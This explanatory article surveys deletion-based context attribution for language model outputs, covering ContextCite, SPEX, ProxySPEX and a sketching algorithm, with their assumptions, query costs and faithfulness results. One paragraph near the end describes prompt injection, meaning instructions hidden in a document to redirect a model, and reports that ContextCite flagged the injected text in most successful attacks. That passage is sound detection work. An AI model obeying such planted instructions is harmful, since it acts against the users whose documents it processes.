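Some interfaces hide these probabilities. For a yes/no answer, a user can estimate them to within 0.05 by repeating the prompt about 740 times, as when estimating a rule's precision. A long response may never recur word for word, so the user needs a looser measure, such as similarity in meaning. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) adapts LIME to this situation, scoring each deletion by how much the generated text deteriorates. The paper tests the method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9B-It and GPT-4o mini, treating all three as closed models.

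### The number of possible deletions

With 20 documents, there are about a million (2²⁰) possible prompts. At one query per second, trying them all would take 12 days. With 100 sentences, there are about 10³⁰ possible prompts. Even a search limited to groups of up to five sentences takes more than 79 million queries, as in the earlier search near an instance.

Deciding relevancy for an arbitrary model can require testing it on about half of all possible inputs, so methods for long prompts have to rely on assumptions about the model. The usual assumption is sparsity, meaning that only a few parts of the prompt, or a few small groups of parts, have much effect on the response.

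### ContextCite

ContextCite assumes that only a few sentences matter and that their effects add up. It creates altered prompts by deleting each sentence with a probability of one half. For each altered prompt, it computes the probability p of the original response and converts it to ln(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value. It then fits a linear model that predicts this number from which sentences remain. As in LIME, the linear model's weights are the scores, but ContextCite counts every altered prompt equally instead of giving more weight to those close to the original.

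The fitting method, LASSO, penalises large weights and sets many weights to exactly zero. Ordinary regression needs at least as many data points as weights, but LASSO can work with fewer if most of the true weights are zero. In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 32 deletions for a context of 98 sentences. They cite a result that the number of deletions needed is on the order of k log d, where d is the number of sentences and k is the number that matter.

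ContextCite was tested on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three tasks: answering questions about a Wikipedia article (166 sentences on average), answering questions that require combining several documents (42 sentences), and summarizing news articles (32 sentences). The baselines were deleting one sentence at a time, the model's attention weights, its gradients, and the similarity in meaning between each sentence and the response.

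In one test, Cohen-Wang and colleagues deleted the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the log-probability of the response fell. ContextCite matched or outperformed every baseline with only 32 deletions. In the other test, they compared the predicted and actual rankings of random deletions and reported high rank correlations. The correlations were lower when the features were words, perhaps because a response depends on more words than sentences, or because words depend more on each other.

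### The same scores for opposite cases

Linear scores can't show how parts of a prompt combine. Suppose a prompt contains two documents, and the output is 1 if the model gives its original answer and 0 otherwise. The model needs both documents to answer one question, but either document is enough to answer another. If we delete each document independently with probability 0.5, the best linear fit gives each document a score of 0.5 for both questions, so the scores don't distinguish the two cases.

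Repeated information also lowers the scores. If any one of ten documents is enough to produce the answer, all ten are relevant, but each has an exact score of only 1/512. With 32 random deletions, there is only a 3% chance that at least one removes all ten. If none does, the answer never changes and every score is zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues name repeated information as a case where a linear model may fail.

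### SPEX and ProxySPEX

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, look for groups of features as well as single ones. They write the output as a sum with one coefficient for each possible group. The coefficient counts positively if the prompt contains an even number of the group's members, and negatively if it contains an odd number. These are the coefficients for the two questions above:

| | No documents | Document 1 | Document 2 | Both |
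|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | 1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 | 1/4 |
| Either is enough | 3/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 |

The sign of the last coefficient distinguishes documents that work together from documents that substitute for each other.

There are 2ⁿ coefficients for n features, but SPEX assumes that only a few are large and that these belong to small groups of features. It chooses the deletions so that the coefficients fall into a modest number of sums, most of which contain at most one large coefficient. Changing the deletions in a planned way then flips the signs of some coefficients, depending on which features are in each coefficient's group. The pattern of flips identifies the group, much as an error-correcting code recovers a message from a noisy signal. SPEX subtracts each coefficient it finds from the sums and searches them again.

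In the main experiments, this took 31,488 model calls for a prompt with 93 to 215 features and 43,008 for one with about 1,000 to 2,000. With 14 features or fewer, trying every deletion takes fewer calls. Kang and colleagues tested DistilBERT, a small language model, on film reviews and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on two sets of questions. They measured faithfulness by R², the share of the variation in the model's output under new random deletions that a method predicts. A perfect method has an R² of 1, and always predicting the average gives 0.

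| Task | Features | SPEX | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 64–127 words | 0.87 | 0.66 | −1.17 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| Questions needing arithmetic or counting (DROP) | 128–255 words | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Questions needing arithmetic or counting (DROP) | 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.43 | −5.29 |
| Questions about several documents (HotpotQA) | 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | −1.09 |
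| Questions about several documents (HotpotQA) | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

SHAP does badly here partly because its scores aren't meant to predict random deletions. Kang and colleagues also compared SPEX with methods that list every group up to a fixed size. One that lists all pairs did slightly better than SPEX on HotpotQA prompts with 32 to 63 sentences (R² of 0.59 against 0.57), but such methods become impractical for longer prompts.

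Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found that when a group has a large coefficient, the groups with one member fewer usually do too. Their method, *ProxySPEX*, uses this as a further assumption to reduce the number of calls. It fits boosted decision trees, which learn this kind of structure well, to the results of random deletions, then calculates the coefficients from the trees and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough in two of the tasks.

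For n features, the experiments used between 2n·log₂(n) and 8n·log₂(n) calls to the model, which is about 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 features. On film reviews and image captions, ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many calls as SPEX for the same faithfulness. Across these two tasks and the question-answering datasets DROP and HotpotQA, ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than LASSO on average. The models were DistilBERT for the reviews, the image-and-text model CLIP for the captions, and Llama models for the questions (the paper's main text and appendix name different versions). In simulations where groups of five features mattered but their subgroups didn't, ProxySPEX's trees did worse.

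### What do the methods guarantee?

At most, these methods guarantee accurate predictions of how deleting parts of a prompt affects the model's output, and only if their assumptions hold. The result behind ContextCite assumes that these effects are sparse and add up. Kang and colleagues leave the theoretical analysis of SPEX to future work, and Butler and colleagues describe their formula for the number of model calls as a heuristic.

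Users can test the predictions on deletions that they did not use for fitting, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend. But if each of 100 sentences has a 50% chance of deletion, between 40 and 60 sentences remain about 96% of the time. A method that predicts well on these prompts may still fail to predict the effect of removing one or two sentences from the full prompt.

Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, give an algorithm that estimates the model's output after deleting each part of the prompt on its own. They prove that, with 99% probability, all the errors are at most on the order of ε. The number of calls to the model is on the order of √(ln(1/ε))/ε, however long the prompt is. For ε = 0.01, this is about 215 calls, ignoring constant factors. They also prove that no algorithm can reduce the number of calls by more than a constant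 factor in the worst case.

The guarantee requires stability, which roughly means complicated interactions between parts of the prompt have very little effect. The algorithm also calculates derivatives inside the model, so query access is not enough. Liaw and colleagues report accurate estimates for Llama-3.2-1B on a small retrieval task. Even exact results would not determine relevancy, because no single deletion changes the answer in the example with ten documents.

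Most of these models are also small. The tests of ContextCite, SPEX and ProxySPEX used open models with at most 70 billion parameters, apart from one case study on a July 2024 version of GPT-4o mini. It is unclear whether a few small interactions would also explain the responses of the largest commercial models.

### What can a user check by deleting text?

A user can check some claims directly, without any scores. This requires a rule for when two responses give the same answer, such as naming the same person, and a model that always responds to the same prompt in the same way. For a context with n sentences, the checks are:

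| Claim | Check | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence is necessary | Deleting it changes the answer | 1 |
| A group of k sentences is a minimal contrastive set | Deleting the whole group changes the answer, but deleting any smaller part of it doesn't | 2ᵏ − 1 |
| A group of k sentences is sufficient | No deletion of other sentences changes the answer | 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ − 1 |

The last check is impractical for long prompts. A quicker test is to delete everything outside the group at once. The group isn't sufficient if the answer changes, but an unchanged answer doesn't prove sufficiency, because putting some of the deleted text back could still change it.

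Cohen-Wang and colleagues had Llama-3-8B answer questions again using only the sentences with the highest ContextCite scores, and its answers improved on both datasets they tried. They suggest that irrelevant text had distracted the model. If so, adding text can change an answer even when the sentences that support it are still in the prompt.

Scores can still help a user decide what to check. For example, they could take the ten highest-scoring sentences and try all 1,023 ways of deleting some of them. This finds every minimal contrastive set within the ten, and every sentence in those sets is relevant, even if the scores were inaccurate. If the model's responses to the same prompt vary, each check takes many runs. At 740 runs per prompt, testing 100 sentences for necessity would take 74,000 queries.

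Deletion is also a useful check for prompt injection, where someone hides instructions to the model in a document. ContextCite gave the injected text the highest score in more than 95% of successful attacks. In one exception, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about a town, and the highest-scoring sentence was about a protester who had set himself on fire. The model still refused without the injected text, so the injection was not necessary for the refusal.

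If a model learned a fact in training and gives the same answer no matter which parts of the context we delete, then no part of the context is relevant to that answer, even a sentence that states it. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) is about this problem.

### Does deletion create unnatural prompts?

One objection to all these methods is that deleting text can change the meaning of what remains. Kang and colleagues give the example "Her acting never fails to impress", which stays fluent but takes on the opposite meaning when "never" is deleted. In a three-sentence example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York, and "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. Deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John.

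SPEX and ProxySPEX replace words with a placeholder instead of deleting them, to mark where text is missing. But text full of placeholders is also unusual, and a model may respond to the placeholders themselves. Cohen-Wang and colleagues accept that other ways of removing information might work better than theirs. Using whole documents as features should help, since documents depend less on each other than sentences do. A user could also delete dependent sentences together, which is similar to excluding impossible inputs from the definition of sufficiency.

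How serious the objection is depends on what the user wants to know. A developer deciding which search results to leave out of a prompt can delete whole results, since that is the change they are considering. Changing a particular fact may be a better test of whether the model used it. For example, if a document gives a person's year of birth as 1990, the user could change it to 1980 and see whether the age in the response changes.

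To see how deleting part of a prompt changes the response, the user would have to let the model write the whole response again. ContextCite can score the parts of a prompt for one sentence of a response, but it keeps the earlier sentences fixed. Suppose a model is given a document containing a man's birth year, and writes that he was born in 1990 and then that he is 34. Deleting the year from the document may have little effect on the probability of the second sentence, because the first sentence still contains the year. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that ContextCite might then find no source for the age, although it came from the document.
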